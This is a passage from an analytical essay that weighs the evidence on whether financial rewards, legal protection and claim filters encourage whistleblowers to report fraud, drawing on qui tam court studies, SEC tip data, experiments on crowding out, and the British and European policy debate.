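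Few potential whistleblowers, such as nurses or accountants, follow appeals court rulings, but their lawyers do. The paper notes that law firms publicize important rulings, newspapers covered the larger cases, and lawyers advise whistleblowers on where to file. If the rulings had an effect, much of it probably came from lawyers taking cases they would previously have turned down.

The authors again used the difference-in-differences method, this time comparing the change in the affected courts with the change in courts elsewhere. This accounts for lasting differences between courts, such as Los Angeles always receiving more suits than Alaska, but not for another change that affected the same circuit at the same time.

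They ran each comparison in four versions. Three differ in whether they adjust for local conditions, such as unemployment and the court's caseload. The fourth analyzes each ruling separately, using only the five years before and after it and leaving out the other two affected circuits. The main estimate in the table comes from the simplest version.

| Outcome, per court and year | Average | Main estimate | Range of the four versions |
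|---|---|---|---|
| Suits filed | 2.88 | 6.9% more | 5.0% to 10.7% |
| Length of the government's investigation | 409 days | 36.5% longer | 29.4% to 39.7% |
| Share of suits in which the government intervened | 18.0% | 3.2 points higher | 3.0 to 5.2 points |
| Share of suits that settled | 18.5% | 3.0 points higher | 1.9 to 3.1 points |
| Share in which an employee had reported internally first | 16.5% | 1.3 points higher | 0.1 to 1.3 points |

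The paper gives the changes in intervention and settlement as 3.2% and 3%, but these are percentage points. The share of suits that settled rose from about 18.5% to 21.5%, a relative increase of 16%.

The 6.9% increase in the number of suits is modest, equal to one extra suit every five years for an average court. It is also uncertain, because the estimate is significant only at the 10% level and its 95% confidence interval runs from about zero to 14%. But all four versions of the analysis show an increase, and the one that examines each ruling separately shows the largest, at 10.7%. A small positive effect therefore seems more likely than none.

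Longer investigations are a good sign if they mean the government found more to pursue. The authors reason that officials would quickly drop baseless suits, so an increase in such suits should have shortened the average investigation. They also take the higher rates of intervention and settlement as evidence that the extra suits had merit.

These changes look too large to come only from the extra suits. Of every 100 suits under the old rules, 18.5 would settle. After a ruling there are about 107 suits, of which 21.5%, or 23, settle. If the original 100 did no better than before, the seven extra suits would have to account for 4.5 settlements, a success rate of about 65%. Suits that relators had previously thought not worth filing seem unlikely to do more than three times as well as the others. Some of the improvement probably came from suits that relators would have filed anyway, perhaps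 because their lawyers put in more work when the potential payout was larger.

The government may also have changed its behavior. The effects were much smaller in False Claims Act suits that the Justice Department files without a relator, so it is unlikely that officials in the affected circuits simply became more zealous about fraud. But *Killingsworth* also gave the department a new reason to intervene that applies only to relators' suits. Some of the rise in intervention could therefore have occurred even if the quality of relators' evidence had stayed the same.

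Another problem is how the study measures quality. Each figure is an average for one court in one year, and in at least a quarter of these court-years relators filed no suit in the data. The analysis keeps those court-years and seems to record them as zeros. One ordinary suit in a court that would otherwise have had none can raise the measured length of an investigation from zero to more than a year. Because the model uses logarithms, such jumps strongly affect the results. If the rulings brought a first suit, with a 500-day investigation, to 6% of court-years, the measured length would rise by about as much as the study reports, even if no other investigation took longer.

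The result for investigations is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears. The result for settlements has less of this problem, because a worthless suit in a year with no other suits leaves the share that settled at zero. If most of the extra suits had been worthless, the share that settled should have stayed flat or fallen. So the study gives some reason to doubt that larger payouts mainly attract weak claims, though it does not show that the extra suits were better than average.

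The rulings had no clear effect on whether employees told their employers first. The 95% confidence interval for the fully adjusted estimate runs from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 3.3 points, so a large fall is unlikely. Like the study's figures on retaliation, this result covers only employees who eventually sued, and larger awards might have affected other employees differently.

### How far the court rulings can be trusted

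The experiment is smaller than its 94 courts suggest. Only 32 of them are in the affected circuits, and each ruling applied to all the courts in its circuit at once. There were in effect three experiments, and an unrelated local event, such as a busy whistleblower law firm opening in Chicago, could distort the result of any one of them. The paper adjusts its margins of error for the similarity of courts within a circuit, but such adjustments are unreliable with so few affected circuits.

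Two of the three experiments also have their own problems. The Ninth Circuit ruled in 1994, the first year of the data, so there is almost no earlier period for comparison. The estimate for that circuit depends mainly on 2001, when the same court made triple damages subject to the constitutional ban on excessive fines. The paper treats this as the end of the incentive, so a relative fall in the circuit's suits after 2001 would count as evidence that the 1994 ruling had increased them. That is reasonable if nothing else changed in 2001, but it is a less direct test than comparing suits before and after the 1994 ruling.

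The paper describes an appeals court ruling for the plaintiffs in *Amerigroup*, but the decision it cites comes from a federal district court in Illinois. A district court's decision does not bind other courts in the circuit, including those in Indiana and Wisconsin, though this one might still have encouraged relators and their lawyers in the circuit.

Relators might also have moved suits instead of filing new ones. The law lets them sue wherever the defendant does business, so someone accusing a national drug company can choose a court with favorable rules. Dey and colleagues argue that distant lawsuits are expensive, and they found no fall in suits in the unaffected courts. But one extra suit every five years in each of the Eighth Circuit's ten districts is only two suits a year, out of about 270 nationwide in the data. If both came from other circuits, the loss would be hard to distinguish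 from ordinary variation across more than 80 courts.

*Privatizing Plaintiffs* (Nguyen and Perez, 2018) examined a random selection of 500 health-care cases and found that only about 10% of defendants did business in more than one state, so most relators could not have moved their suits to another court. Lawyers told Nguyen and Perez that, for national companies, the choice of court depends partly on the judges' likely views, the availability of witnesses and the size of the expected award. The few relators who could choose would be enough to account for an increase this small.

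Roughly a third of the suits filed are still under seal, which could bias the result in the other direction. If larger payouts led to longer investigations, more of the extra suits would have remained under seal, and the true increase would be larger than 6.9%. This matters most for the Seventh Circuit, where the ruling came only five years before the data end.

Even if the estimates are right, they show only the effect of somewhat increasing an existing reward. Relators in every circuit could already receive up to 30% of the recovery. Introducing a reward where none exists might have a much larger effect, since it would give lawyers a reason to take cases that currently pay nothing. The study also does not report how much each ruling added to the award a relator could expect, so nobody can use it to predict the effect of, say, doubling awards.

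### State laws that doubled some awards

When a state adds an award provision to its false claims law, the change in the award is easy to calculate. Nguyen and Perez studied frauds against Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, which the federal and state governments fund together. In a state without its own award provision, a successful relator receives a percentage of only the federal part of the recovery. Suppose the federal government pays half of a state's Medicaid costs and a case recovers $10 million. A 20% award on the federal half is $1 million. If the state adopts an award provision, the relator also receives 20% of the state's half, and the award doubles to $2 million.

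Many states adopted such provisions for budgetary reasons, because a federal law that took effect in 2006 let states keep a larger share of settlements if their laws encouraged qui tam suits. From 2004 to 2016, 19 states began to allow qui tam suits under their own laws, nearly always adding an award provision at the same time. Because the states made these changes in different years, the researchers could compare the number of suits in states with and without the larger awards.

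Nguyen and Perez conclude that the laws did not increase the number of suits, but their estimates are mixed. In one version of the analysis, adding award and qui tam provisions raised the number by 0.11 suits per million residents a year, almost half the average of 0.23, and the result was statistically significant. The effect was no longer significant once they allowed for public awareness, which they measured by how often people in each state searched Google for terms such as "qui tam" and "whistleblower". It was also not significant when they compared each state only with itself over time.

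Controlling for Google searches may hide part of the effect of larger awards. If a state doubles awards, law firms have more reason to advertise, and employees who see the advertisements may look up the law before they sue. Larger awards would then bring in suits partly through searches, and controlling for searches would make the awards seem less effective than they were. But searches could also rise for unrelated reasons, such as a famous case in the news, so leaving them out could distort the estimate too.

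The data are a bigger limitation. They cover only 1,313 health-care suits that ended in settlements, so we cannot tell from them how many suits relators filed. The government had joined 81% of these suits, whereas it joins about a quarter of all qui tam suits. If larger awards brought in a hundred weak suits that all failed, the data would not change. The study found no effect on the government's willingness to join a case, but a sample of settled suits is poorly suited to detecting frivolous ones.

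Suits were also rare, with four or fewer in 95% of state-years. A 6.9% increase, as in the court study, would add about 0.016 suits per million residents, and the state study's margin of error is several times larger. The two studies therefore don't contradict each other, because the state laws might have had the same small effect as the court rulings but one that the researchers couldn't detect.

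Nguyen and Perez offer a plausible reason why any effect might be small. Employees have to recognize fraud before they can respond to an award. One unnecessary operation may just reflect a doctor's judgment, so a nurse who notices it cannot know whether the hospital is cheating Medicaid. Even a nurse who sees a pattern may have no access to the bills. A larger award gives someone with good evidence more reason to come forward, but it does little for someone who is unsure or cannot prove anything. If most unreported fraud is seen only by people in that position, a lack of evidence limits the number of reports more than the size of awards does.

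The study also found that cases took longer in states with stronger laws. Award and qui tam provisions added about 27% to the length of a case, and state penalties as high as the federal ones added about 40%, though the effect of penalties was not significant when each state was compared only with itself. Dey and colleagues treat longer investigations as evidence of better information, while Nguyen and Perez emphasize their cost to the government. Both may be right, since a complicated fraud can be worth pursuing even if it takes investigators years.

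Public investigators seem to have done less after states raised their penalties. Each state has a Medicaid Fraud Control Unit, which investigates providers whether or not a relator has sued. These units opened about 16 fewer investigations a year per 100,000 Medicaid enrollees after their states adopted the higher civil penalties; the average was 34. The award provisions themselves had no clear effect. The units may have left more of the work to private suits or shifted their effort to longer cases. If they did cut back, an increase in qui tam suits would overstate the increase in total enforcement.

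### What yearly totals can and cannot show

Supporters of rewards often cite the number of reports that the programs receive. According to Nguyen and Perez, qui tam suits rose from fewer than ten a year before the 1986 amendments to more than 400 a year afterwards, a far larger change than any of the three studies found. Larger rewards may not explain the whole rise, because Congress made other changes in 1986 besides increasing whistleblowers' shares, and federal spending on health care grew greatly in the following decades.

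Yearly totals also vary a lot when the terms of the reward stay the same. In the data that Dey and colleagues used, relators filed 375 suits in 1997, 188 in 2001 and 307 in 2004, not counting suits still under seal. Congress did not change the relator's percentage during those years and has not changed the main percentages since, so they cannot explain why relators filed a record 1,297 suits in fiscal 2025. Larger potential recoveries, more active law firms or more fraud might each have contributed.

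The SEC's totals are even easier to misread. Its program received 12,210 tips in fiscal 2021, according to Phillips & Cohen's *SEC’s Office of the Whistleblower Has Record-Setting Year*, and about 27,000 in fiscal 2025. But in 2024 the agency disclosed that two people had submitted more than half of that year's tips, which the law firm Arnold & Porter (2024) called an important asterisk on the apparent record. According to the SEC, the same two people also submitted nearly 7,000 tips in 2023 and about 12,000 in 2025. The table shows the totals with and without their tips. Separate figures for the two are not available for 2021 and 2022, so the last column assumes that they sent few or no tips in those years.

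| Fiscal year | All tips | Tips from the two people | Tips from everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 12,210 | – | about 12,200 |
| 2022 | 12,322 | – | about 12,300 |
| 2023 | 18,354 | nearly 7,000 | about 11,400 |
| 2024 | 24,980 | over 14,000 | just under 11,000 |
| 2025 | about 27,000 | about 12,000 | about 15,000 |

Without the two mass filers, the apparent surge in tips in 2023 and 2024 becomes a slight decline. Tips did rise by more than a third in 2025, while the total awarded fell by about three quarters. In 2023, tips from other filers fell while the agency awarded a record of nearly $600 million.

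A delayed response to awards is a more plausible explanation for these figures than people reporting less when awards are high. Someone who reads about a huge award in 2023 may not discover a fraud until 2025, and few people who sent tips in 2025 could have known how little the agency would award that year. It is also unclear which figure potential tipsters notice. The number of people who received awards fell from more than 100 in 2022 to 68 in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *SEC payouts to whistleblowers plummet despite record surge in tips* (2023), even though one of them received the largest award in the program's history. Five yearly totals are too few to separate these influences from changes in the amount of fraud or in public interest in cryptocurrency scams.

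Most tips may also come from outsiders. In 2025, the most common subjects were market manipulation (28%) and fraudulent investment offerings (27%), which traders and cheated investors can often see for themselves. Only 11% of tips, roughly 3,000, concerned companies' disclosures and finances, where an employee is more likely to have special knowledge. That was up from about 2,000 the year before. This increase is more relevant to whether insiders are coming forward than the total of 27,000, although tipsters choose the category themselves and many in 2024 chose none.

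Insiders made up about 62% of those who received SEC awards in fiscal 2024. Of that year's 47 recipients, 27 had prompted the agency to open an investigation or examination, and the others had contributed to one already under way. Their information was clearly useful, but we cannot tell from these figures how many of them would have reported without the prospect of an award.

Insiders filed most of the qui tam suits in the period that Dey and colleagues studied. Among relators in suits with court papers, 68% were current or former employees, 4.5% were customers, and well under 1% were private investigators. About 20% had an unknown connection to the company. Employees' suits settled 27% of the time, compared with 14.5% for customers' suits and 13% for contractors'.

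The mix may have changed since 2012. A firm can now use software to search public payment records for suspicious patterns and file many suits without speaking to an employee, although the public disclosure bar may defeat some of them. The total of 1,297 suits in 2025 does not show how many came from such firms. If they filed most of the additional suits, the record total would be evidence that rewards attract data analysts, and the number of insiders coming forward might not have risen.

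## What money adds to conscience and legal protection

Large awards probably bring in more reports than they deter, but small ones may deter more than they bring in. Employees also seem to report more when losing their job would hurt them less, even without an award. Most of the evidence on awards comes from experiments with students and survey respondents, and much of the evidence on protection concerns workplace safety, so it is hard to apply either to an accountant who has found a fraud.

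The studies of courts and states could measure only the net change in suits. If larger awards had persuaded ten people to sue and discouraged three others, the researchers would have seen only an increase of seven suits. An experimenter can look for discouragement directly by offering money to some people and comparing them with others who face the same choice without the offer.

### How payment can weaken a moral motive

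Crowding out happens when an offer of payment for an act weakens the moral motive for doing it. Researchers have suggested several ways this could happen to whistleblowers. People who would admire an unpaid whistleblower may think a paid one greedy, so the whistleblower can expect less approval. The offer may also change how insiders see the decision, even if nobody else learns of it. James Wainberg, an accounting professor quoted by Hellegaard (2017), argues that mentioning money turns a question about doing the right thing into an analysis of costs and benefits. Some people may also object to taking money for getting someone else punished.

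The earlier inequality, which left out moral motives, can include this effect. Let A be the expected award after the discount for waiting, and let C again be the personal cost of reporting. Let M be the sum of money that would matter to the insider as much as doing the right thing does. Without an award, the insider reports if M is greater than C. With an award, the insider reports if

A + M − k > C

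where k is the part of the moral motive that the offer destroys. The award makes reporting more attractive only if A is greater than k.

Suppose reporting would cost a nurse $100,000, doing the right thing is worth $105,000 to her, and any offer of payment reduces that value by $10,000. With no award, she reports. An expected award of $1,000 lowers the total benefit of reporting to $96,000, so she keeps quiet. An expected award of $140,000 raises it to $235,000, so she reports. A colleague facing the same cost and the same reduction, but to whom doing the right thing is worth only $20,000, reports only in the last case.

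Nobody can measure M or k this precisely, but the example shows how a small award could reduce reporting while a large one increases it. An experiment that tests only one award size therefore cannot establish whether awards work.

### A simulated company

Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2020), in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, tested whether rewards weaken the wish for public approval. They recruited 471 students at the University of California, Santa Barbara, and divided most of them into companies of one manager and two employees. In each session, six others played the public. Members of a company first did tasks together, such as guessing which of two artists had painted a picture, and one member's correct answer earned money for all three. These tasks were meant to create some of the loyalty that real employees often feel.

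The employees then earned money for the company by adding numbers. The manager could double the company's fund by solving harder problems or by breaking the law, which took $1 from each member of the public. Employees received a share of the fund, so they gained from the offense too. Each employee had to say in advance whether they would report the manager for breaking the law. Blowing the whistle cost the employee $2.50 and the manager $7, and it did not repay the public.

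The researchers varied this basic game in three ways. In some sessions, a whistleblower received a reward of $5, which turned the loss of $2.50 into a gain of $2.50. In some, members of the public could send the whistleblower a smiling, neutral or frowning face. And in some, the public knew that the manager's offense cost them money. Each of the eight combinations had between 20 and 34 employees, and the table shows how many were willing to blow the whistle.

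| Public knew of its loss | Public could send faces | No reward | $5 reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 19% | 59% |
| No | Yes | 9% | 40% |
| Yes | No | 23% | 21% |
| Yes | Yes | 18% | 57% |

Overall, about 17% of employees were willing to report without a reward and 46% with one. The 17% were prepared to lose money to punish a manager whose offense had benefited them, so conscience, or something like it, clearly had some influence. Loyalty did too, since employees who had gained more from their teammates' work in the earlier tasks were less willing to report.

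The experiment gives no evidence that the $5 reward made whistleblowers look greedy. If it had, the reward should have had less effect when the public could send faces, but it raised willingness to blow the whistle by 39 percentage points when the public knew of its loss and could respond. The public did not seem to mind the payment, since nobody sent a frowning face to a whistleblower who had received a reward.

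The odd result is in the third row, where the reward had no effect. Butler and colleagues suggest that this may be a different kind of crowding out, in which payment displaces the stronger moral motive employees feel when the victims know they are being harmed. But there is little sign of a stronger motive in the data. Among employees who were not offered a reward, five of 22 were willing to report in that condition, compared with five of 26 when the public was unaware of its loss. The researchers did not design the experiment to test this idea, and the groups were small, so I would want to see the result replicated before relying on it.

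### Rewards that reduced reporting

Other researchers have found that offering money can reduce reporting. Feldman and Lobel (2010), in *The Incentives Matrix*, used survey scenarios to compare rewards with legal protection, a duty to report and penalties for keeping quiet. According to Nyreröd and Spagnolo (2021), in *A Fresh Look at Whistleblower Rewards*, a $1,000 reward slightly reduced reporting, while a $1 million reward increased it. Where people felt no moral imperative to report, a low reward was the worst option, producing less reporting than protection or a duty alone.

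Crowding out does not easily explain that last result, because people who feel no moral imperative have little moral motive to lose. They may instead take a small sum as a sign that the authorities do not care much about the offense, whereas a legal duty suggests that they do. Most respondents also did not regard reporting for a low reward as good citizenship, so the offer may have removed a reason to report without adding a financial one.

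Berger, Perreault and Wainberg studied what happens when a reward program exists but will not pay for a particular report. Their experiment had 166 graduate accounting students, according to ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018). In certain contexts, having a reward program led to less reporting than having none. In the inequality, this is the case where A is zero but k is not.

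The SEC's threshold could create this situation. An accountant who expects a fraud to bring sanctions of $900,000 cannot expect an award, and if accountants have come to see reporting as paid work because of the program, reporting this fraud may not seem worth the trouble. But few insiders could predict the sanctions accurately enough to be sure of getting nothing, so the effect should be strongest for frauds that are obviously small.

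The best evidence that payment can backfire among real employees comes from Afghanistan, where Fiorin asked 2,040 civil servants in 151 schools to report confidentially on their colleagues' absences. Only some of the civil servants could earn money for a report. Some also saw examples of the penalties that absent colleagues might face, while others understood that the reports were purely for research.

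*Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing* found that payment reduced reporting by 32% when a report could hurt a colleague. Without payment, 15% of participants reported a colleague in this situation, so the reduction would bring the figure down to about 10%. The paid reports were no less accurate. Payment increased reporting when reports could not hurt anyone, so the likely explanation is that people disliked being paid to harm someone they worked with.

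### Size, certainty and severity

The size of the reward explains much of the conflict between these results. Fiorin paid about $1.30, and a $1,000 reward slightly reduced reporting in Feldman and Lobel's survey. In the same survey, a $1 million reward made people more willing to report, as did a $56,000 reward in a tax experiment by Farrar, Hausserman and Rennie. Spagnolo and Nyreröd (2019) report in *Financial Incentives for Whistleblowers* that larger rewards increased reporting more in another tax experiment, by Breuer.

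But a $5 reward worked well in the simulated company, so the absolute amount cannot be the whole explanation. The size of the reward relative to what a person loses by reporting probably matters more. The $5 was twice what the student lost by reporting. For someone who earns the median salary of $50,600 and might lose their job, $1,000 is about a week's pay. Afghan civil servants who reported confidentially may have had little to lose, so the harm to colleagues seems to explain that result better than the size of the payment.

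Anecdotal evidence from governments also suggests that small rewards attract few reports. South Korea began paying for reports of price-fixing in 2002, with a maximum of $19,000. It raised the maximum to $94,000 the next year because reporting had not met expectations, then to about $1 million in 2005 and $2.8 million in 2012. Nyreröd and Spagnolo also describe an American anti-money-laundering law that for decades allowed rewards of up to $150,000, though they know of nobody who received that sum.

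A large reward may increase whistleblowing overall even if it weakens insiders' other motives for reporting, an effect known as crowding out. Huffman and Bognanno (2018), in *High-Powered Performance Pay and Crowding out of Non-Monetary Motives*, found that even strong financial incentives weakened other motives in a real work setting, although such incentives tend to raise output. If the same is true of whistleblowing, an insider attracted by a possible $5 million award who then learns that the award is unlikely might be less willing to report than if nobody had mentioned money.

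The certainty of an award therefore matters as well as its size. A student who reported a lawbreaking manager was certain to receive the $5, whereas most relators collect nothing. A lower chance of payment reduces A, but it may not reduce k, since just thinking about an award could change how an insider sees the decision. Nyreröd and Spagnolo argue that crowding out has little relevance to the American programs because the smallest possible award is around $100,000. That figure is right for a successful SEC tip, since 10% of $1 million is $100,000, but a qui tam suit can recover much less. Even a $100,000 award has an expected value of only $10,000 if the chance of receiving it is 10%.

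There is less evidence on how the severity of an offense changes the effect of a small reward. A grave offense gives people a stronger moral reason to report, so a small payment might displace more of that motivation, or people might be so determined to act that the payment makes no difference. Feldman and Lobel's most negative finding about low rewards concerns people who felt no moral imperative to report, so it does not show that small rewards do the most damage when the offense is severe.

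Nyreröd and Spagnolo also note that whistleblowers can refuse an award, as a Deutsche Bank employee did after becoming eligible for a large one from the SEC. Refusing protects the reputation of someone who wants to show pure motives, though colleagues may suspect greed for years before there is an award to refuse. It does less for an insider who has already started thinking in terms of costs and benefits. Another approach is to pay a reward that benefits others. Kelly, Lennard and Tian found that such rewards made people more likely to report and motivated them no less than cash, although their study concerned companies' internal programs.

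Very large awards might also reduce reporting for a reason unrelated to conscience. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes a theoretical model by Ronghuo Zheng and Lin Nan in which companies respond to large awards by telling employees less, so employees have less to report.

### From students to employees

The students in the simulated company earned $29 on average for 60 to 90 minutes, and reporting put at most $2.50 of that at risk. They were unlikely to lose even that, because a student's answer affected pay only if the manager broke the law, a random draw selected that student over the other employee, and another draw selected that stage of the session for payment. Only about 8% of managers broke the law, and three of the 103 companies had both a lawbreaking manager and a selected employee who was willing to report. No student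 risked a career, and the students had known their colleagues for less than two hours.

These differences could bias the results in either direction. Following one's conscience is easy when it costs $2.50, so the 17% who would report without payment may far exceed the share of real employees who would. But awards in the millions could tempt people who would ignore a $5 reward. The percentages in the table are therefore a poor guide to how many employees would respond to an SEC award. The comparisons between groups are more useful, because the sessions differed only in the reward, the faces and what the public knew.

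Survey respondents risk nothing, and they may not know how they would behave. *The Incentives Matrix* mentions a "holier-than-thou effect", people's tendency to think themselves more ethical than others. People affected by it would understate how much money would sway them, as successful relators may have done when they denied that an award had motivated them. Respondents can also imagine a reward of $1 million more easily than five years of litigation.

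Accounting students are a somewhat better match for the people who find fraud in company accounts, but they too don't depend on the employer in the scenario for their income. Fiorin's experiment is the most realistic of the group in one respect, because its civil servants had real jobs and colleagues. In other respects it is far from American fraud cases, because the offense was absence from work, the accused were peers rather than executives, and the payment was far too small to cover legal fees.

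The court rulings that raised payouts partly test whether money discourages whistleblowers. They involved real relators with careers at risk, and suits rose by an estimated 6.9%, so at that scale larger awards probably attracted more people than they discouraged. But relators could already receive an award before the rulings. If the offer of any payment is enough to weaken a moral motive, that effect had already occurred, and comparing larger with smaller awards would miss it. A government introducing its first reward program would face both a larger benefit and a larger risk than one raising existing awards.

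### Protection without payment

A government can also encourage reports by reducing C. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom scandals, strengthened employees' protection against dismissal for reporting fraud. It also required the audit committees of listed companies to set up a confidential channel for complaints about accounting, but it did not offer a reward.

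Dyck and colleagues compared who exposed large frauds before and after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The share exposed by employees fell from 18% to 13%, and they found no evidence that the new protection had encouraged employees to come forward. They suggest that keeping a job is a small benefit compared with the harm of being ostracized by colleagues, that a protected employee may still never be promoted, and that protection does not help if the fraud bankrupts the company.

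The fall in the employees' share from 18% to 13% is weak evidence for these explanations, though they are plausible. Several other reforms that took effect at about the same time gave auditors and the SEC more reason to look for fraud. The auditors' share of exposed frauds rose from 6% to 24%, and the SEC's from 5% to 10%. These increases alone could account for the fall.

Suppose that, of 100 frauds exposed before the Act, employees exposed 18, and auditors and the SEC together exposed 11. If auditors and the SEC then exposed 46 and everyone else exposed as many as before, the total would rise to 135, and the employees' share would fall from 18% to 13%. The same fall could therefore have occurred even if no employee became less willing to report.

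The sample is also small, with fewer than 30 frauds exposed by employees over the whole period, and it ends in 2004, only two years after the Act, when many employees would not yet have known about their new rights. The Act may also have increased reporting that the study could not detect. The comparison left out frauds that a company's own management or board exposed, so it would have missed any case in which an employee used the new confidential channel and the board then revealed the fraud.

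Better evidence comes from state courts. Most American employees work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them without giving a reason. Over several decades, many states adopted an exception that forbids firing someone for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for an injury at work. Johnson, Schwab and Koval (2024), in *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety*, found that this exception substantially reduced injuries. They estimate that its spread explains 14% of the decline in fatal injury rates between 1979 and 1994.

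This effect on safety does not show how many more employees reported hazards. Employers may have made workplaces safer because they could no longer silence complaints with threats, or because injured workers felt free to claim compensation. In either case, protection improved safety without a reward. Protection alone might do less to encourage reports of fraud, because workers benefit directly when an employer fixes a dangerous machine, whereas an accountant may gain nothing from the end of a fraud.

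Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) tested more directly how the cost of retaliation affects reporting. They studied large increases in unemployment benefits, which reduce the cost of losing a job but do not reward reporting. After the increases, employees filed more workplace safety complaints with the regulator. Violations and penalties also rose, so at least some of the additional complaints had merit.

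The effects appeared mainly at companies where poorer employee relations and weaker internal controls and monitoring suggested that retaliation was more likely. This supports the view that fear of dismissal had kept people quiet. Recessions would not so easily explain this pattern, although governments often raise benefits during recessions, and recessions could themselves affect safety or workers' grievances.

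Unemployment benefits also reach dismissed employees when they need the money, within weeks and whether or not the government wins the case. An award is uncertain and usually takes years. For a cautious person, a modest but dependable reduction in C may therefore be worth more than a larger increase in A. But the benefits replace only part of lost pay for a limited time, so they would not help a well-paid executive much.

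Laws against retaliation do not always protect whistleblowers. An employee who sues has to show that the report caused the dismissal, and the employer can blame poor performance. Spagnolo and Nyreröd note that courts often struggle to establish the cause and therefore to award adequate compensation. Even if a report is confidential, the employer may work out who made it, since most whistleblowers complain inside the company first and only a few people may have had access to the evidence. Spagnolo and Nyreröd regard awards partly as compensation for harm that the courts cannot measure. This seems a good argument for combining awards with protection, although a whistleblower whose case fails receives no award and needs compensation just as much.

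Some employees keep quiet for reasons that neither money nor protection addresses. According to Heese and Leonelli (2025), in *The Effects of Regulators Press Releases on Employee Whistleblowing*, they may not know that a program exists or may doubt that the regulator would investigate. A larger award does not motivate an employee who has never heard of it. Regulators increasingly issue press releases, which are inexpensive, to deal with both problems.

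### The policy dispute in Europe and Britain

The European Union's 2019 directive requires member states to protect whistleblowers but does not require them to offer rewards. The European Commission had adopted its package of whistleblowing measures in 2018 without considering financial incentives, according to Lockhart (2024) in *The Inside Track*.

Antoine Deltour's case shows why Europeans might put legal protection before rewards. Deltour, an auditor at PricewaterhouseCoopers in Luxembourg, exposed extensive corporate tax avoidance that the country's government had approved. A court gave him a 12-month suspended sentence for disclosing secret documents, and an appeal court did not quash the conviction until 2018. Someone facing prosecution for a disclosure needs a legal defense more urgently than a share of the money recovered.

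Nyreröd and Spagnolo doubt that the directive will do much to improve enforcement, partly because many whistleblowers suffer retaliation even where the law protects them. A few member states pay small rewards for information about cartels. As of 2019, Hungary and Slovakia each offered 1% of the fine, capped at about €160,000 in Hungary and €100,000 in Slovakia. Rewards this small may not compensate a senior employee for a lost career, and they are closer to the sizes at which crowding out is a concern.

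In 2013, a British parliamentary commission on banking called for research into the American rewards. Britain's financial regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority and the Prudential Regulation Authority, responded in 2014 with a note strongly opposing them. According to Lockhart, the regulators doubted that rewards would bring more or better information or justify their cost, and feared that people in the markets might entrap one another to earn them. They also thought that rewards could undermine companies' internal reporting systems and would benefit only a few whistleblowers.

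Butler and colleagues say the regulators were wrong to claim there was no empirical evidence that incentives increase the number or quality of reports. The health-care comparison by Dyck and colleagues was already available when the regulators made that claim. But it rested on seven frauds, so the regulators had reason to be skeptical even if they overstated their case. The later study of court rulings makes their position harder to defend on the number of reports, though the size of the effect remains quite uncertain.

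The regulators were right that few whistleblowers receive an award. A program can still detect fraud without paying everyone who comes forward, because the chance of an award can be enough to motivate people to report. But if the aim is to treat whistleblowers fairly, a program that pays a few people millions and leaves others unemployed is plainly inadequate without some other support.

Britain's competition authority did offer rewards of up to £100,000 for information about cartels. In 2019 its chair called that limit "far too low" and said payments should reflect the financial impact, lost career prospects and distress that whistleblowers may suffer.

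Lockhart, a researcher at the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, reviewed the American and Canadian evidence and interviewed 39 people, including regulators, lawyers and whistleblowers. The resulting report came out in December 2024, when Britain was considering a reward program for economic crime. It is much more favorable to rewards than the regulators' note. It concludes that rewards have increased reporting by insiders, strengthened companies' compliance and helped whistleblowers get specialist lawyers.

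A possible reward gives lawyers more reason to help an employee before the report than protection laws alone do, because under those laws the employee has no claim until the employer retaliates. That help matters even to an employee acting purely from conscience, who still needs someone to assess the evidence and explain the risks.

Lockhart's report recommends rewards only as part of a wider system that protects and compensates all whistleblowers, with safeguards against malicious reports and conflicts with existing legal duties. It also acknowledges that research on rewards relies heavily on American data and experiments. In the United States, lawyers commonly work for a share of the proceeds and fines can be enormous, so a British program that copied the American percentages might still offer much smaller awards.

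## How the programs filter weak and frivolous claims

Opponents of rewards often warn that they attract frivolous claims, and most claims do fail. Fewer than 30% of the qui tam suits with available court papers settled, and the SEC denies far more award claims than it grants. But people use the word "frivolous" for at least four different things:

- a fabricated accusation, for example by an employee who invents a fraud for money or revenge
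- an honest mistake, for example by a nurse who takes an unusual but legal billing practice for fraud
- a true report that nobody can prove, perhaps because the company destroyed the invoices
- an award claim with no link to the case, for example from someone who sees an SEC notice of a large fine and asks for a share of it

Neither the SEC's denials and bans nor the failure rate of qui tam suits shows how many people lie. The denials and bans concern award claims, so they mainly reflect award claims unrelated to the case and tips that the staff never used. An unrelated claim wastes staff time and delays payment to people who earned it, but it accuses nobody, whereas a fabricated accusation can seriously harm an innocent company. Failed qui tam suits include fabrications, mistakes, true allegations that couldn't be proved, and sound suits that lost on a technical rule, such as the bar on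 suing over a fraud already covered by someone else's suit.

### Making weak claims expensive

One way to discourage weak claims is to make them costly to bring. Casey and Niblett (2014) argue in *Noise Reduction* that this is the main advantage of qui tam suits over SEC tips. In their model, an employee knows how good the evidence is, but the government can find out only through an expensive investigation. The government therefore wants a rule that leads people with strong evidence to report and people with weak evidence to keep quiet. Economists call this a separating equilibrium because each person's choice reveals how strong their evidence is.

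Suppose a company found guilty of fraud pays $20 million, and reporting the fraud costs an employee $250,000, mostly by damaging their career. An employee with strong evidence is certain to win, while one who has heard only a rumor has a 10% chance. The size of the award then determines who comes forward.

| Award share | Expected award, strong evidence | Expected award, weak evidence | Who reports |
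|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $200,000 | $20,000 | Nobody |
| 10% | $2 million | $200,000 | Only those with strong evidence |
| 25% | $5 million | $500,000 | Everyone |

People with strong evidence report once the share exceeds 1.25%, and people with weak evidence also report once it exceeds 12.5%, so a share between these thresholds filters out weak claims.

In the model, 100 of 1,000 contractors can gain $6 million each by cheating, and the government can afford only 50 investigations. If half of the cheats employ someone with strong evidence, and only those employees report, the government can investigate all 50 reports. A contractor that cheats then has a 50% chance of paying $20 million. The expected penalty is $10 million, which is more than the $6 million gain.

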